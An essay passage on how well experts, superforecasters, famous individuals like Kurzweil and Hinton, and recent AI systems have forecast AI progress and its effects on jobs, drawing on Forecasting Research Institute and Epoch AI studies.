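The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. In Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues' *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, or helping substantially to solve one, by 2040. AI solved one in September 2026. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement among them and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so a panel of only a few experts could easily have given a different answer.

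The experts were also too cautious about programming. In late 2025 the median expert thought that AI would solve 14% of the problems in a hard coding test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure soon after the survey closed. The test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct solutions.

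By spring 2026 the superforecasters' views had moved closer to the experts', and on some questions they expected faster progress than the experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from the same people about nine months apart. On a ten-point scale of how important AI will be by 2040, superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 and experts' by 0.20. Superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, and experts by 2030. For AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, superforecasters gave a date of 2047 and experts 2050, assuming that it arrives this century. Superforecasters may have started with too little knowledge of AI, but they revised their forecasts when the evidence changed.

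None of this tests forecasts of AI's effects on society, which can be wrong even a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 people, most of them fairly new to AI work and expecting very fast progress. Their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score was 40%, and the actual figure was 40.7%. They forecast combined annual revenue of $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which was actually $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's biggest problem, about three times the actual share. They guessed too low on revenue and too high on public concern, which suggests that they didn't just exaggerate AI's effects, and they had good data on test scores but much less on everything else.

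A few forecasts will eventually test whether specialists or superforecasters are better at predicting employment. In late 2025 the median expert expected recent entrants to remain about 7% of new hires at 15 large technology companies through 2040, down from 15% in 2023, while superforecasters expected a partial recovery to 10%. Participants in the 2022 tournament also forecast the share of people in OECD countries who will be working or looking for work in 2030. That eight-year forecast is the closest to the ones the panels of the 2010s made.

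### Kurzweil and Hinton

Famous individuals sometimes seem to do better than panels, mainly because people remember their successes. The inventor Ray Kurzweil published a long list of predictions in 1999. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of those for 2009 and judged 86% correct or essentially correct. The researcher Stuart Armstrong later asked volunteers to judge the predictions independently. They found that roughly half of those for 2009 had come true and that more than half of those for 2019 were clearly false.

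The gap between 86% and about half is a good reason not to let forecasters grade their own predictions. Kurzweil's forecast that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 was closer than the 2009 AGI conference panel's forecast of 2040. But one success among so many predictions is little reason to trust the others.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, was much less successful with a forecast about jobs. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later hospitals still need radiologists, and US training programmes offered a record number of places in 2025. Hinton has since said that the remark was too broad and referred only to analysing images. He was an expert on the technology, but his advice also depended on the work radiologists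 do in hospitals, which includes advising other doctors and carrying out procedures as well as reading scans.

### Scores and feedback

Unlike the organisers of the 2010s panels, tournament organisers asked precise questions, collected probabilities, checked the answers and told participants how they had done. Any of these differences could matter more than whether participants answered in rounds. Steinhardt thinks AI experts did better in the tournament than in hallway conversations partly because they had to write down exact numbers and could win a little money. By the second year of Steinhardt's experiment, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, although superforecasters still underestimated progress.

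Ten-year forecasts provide this feedback too slowly, so *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments about milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for each type of forecaster. For jobs, the equivalent would be yearly forecasts of hiring in particular occupations.

In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-range accuracy so far and their views on long-term risks. Accurate short-range forecasters might still turn out to be better at long-range forecasting, but they disagree with each other about the long run, so a good short-range record is not yet a clear guide to whom to believe.

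AI systems have recently become good at forecasting. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, though the human forecasts dated from 2024. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters outscored a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within the range of chance. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that nobody yet knows how far this success extends to less conventional questions. AI systems can answer thousands of short-range questions and learn from the results much faster than a human panel. But researchers can't fairly test today's systems on the 2010s forecasts about jobs, because the systems' training data include the outcomes.
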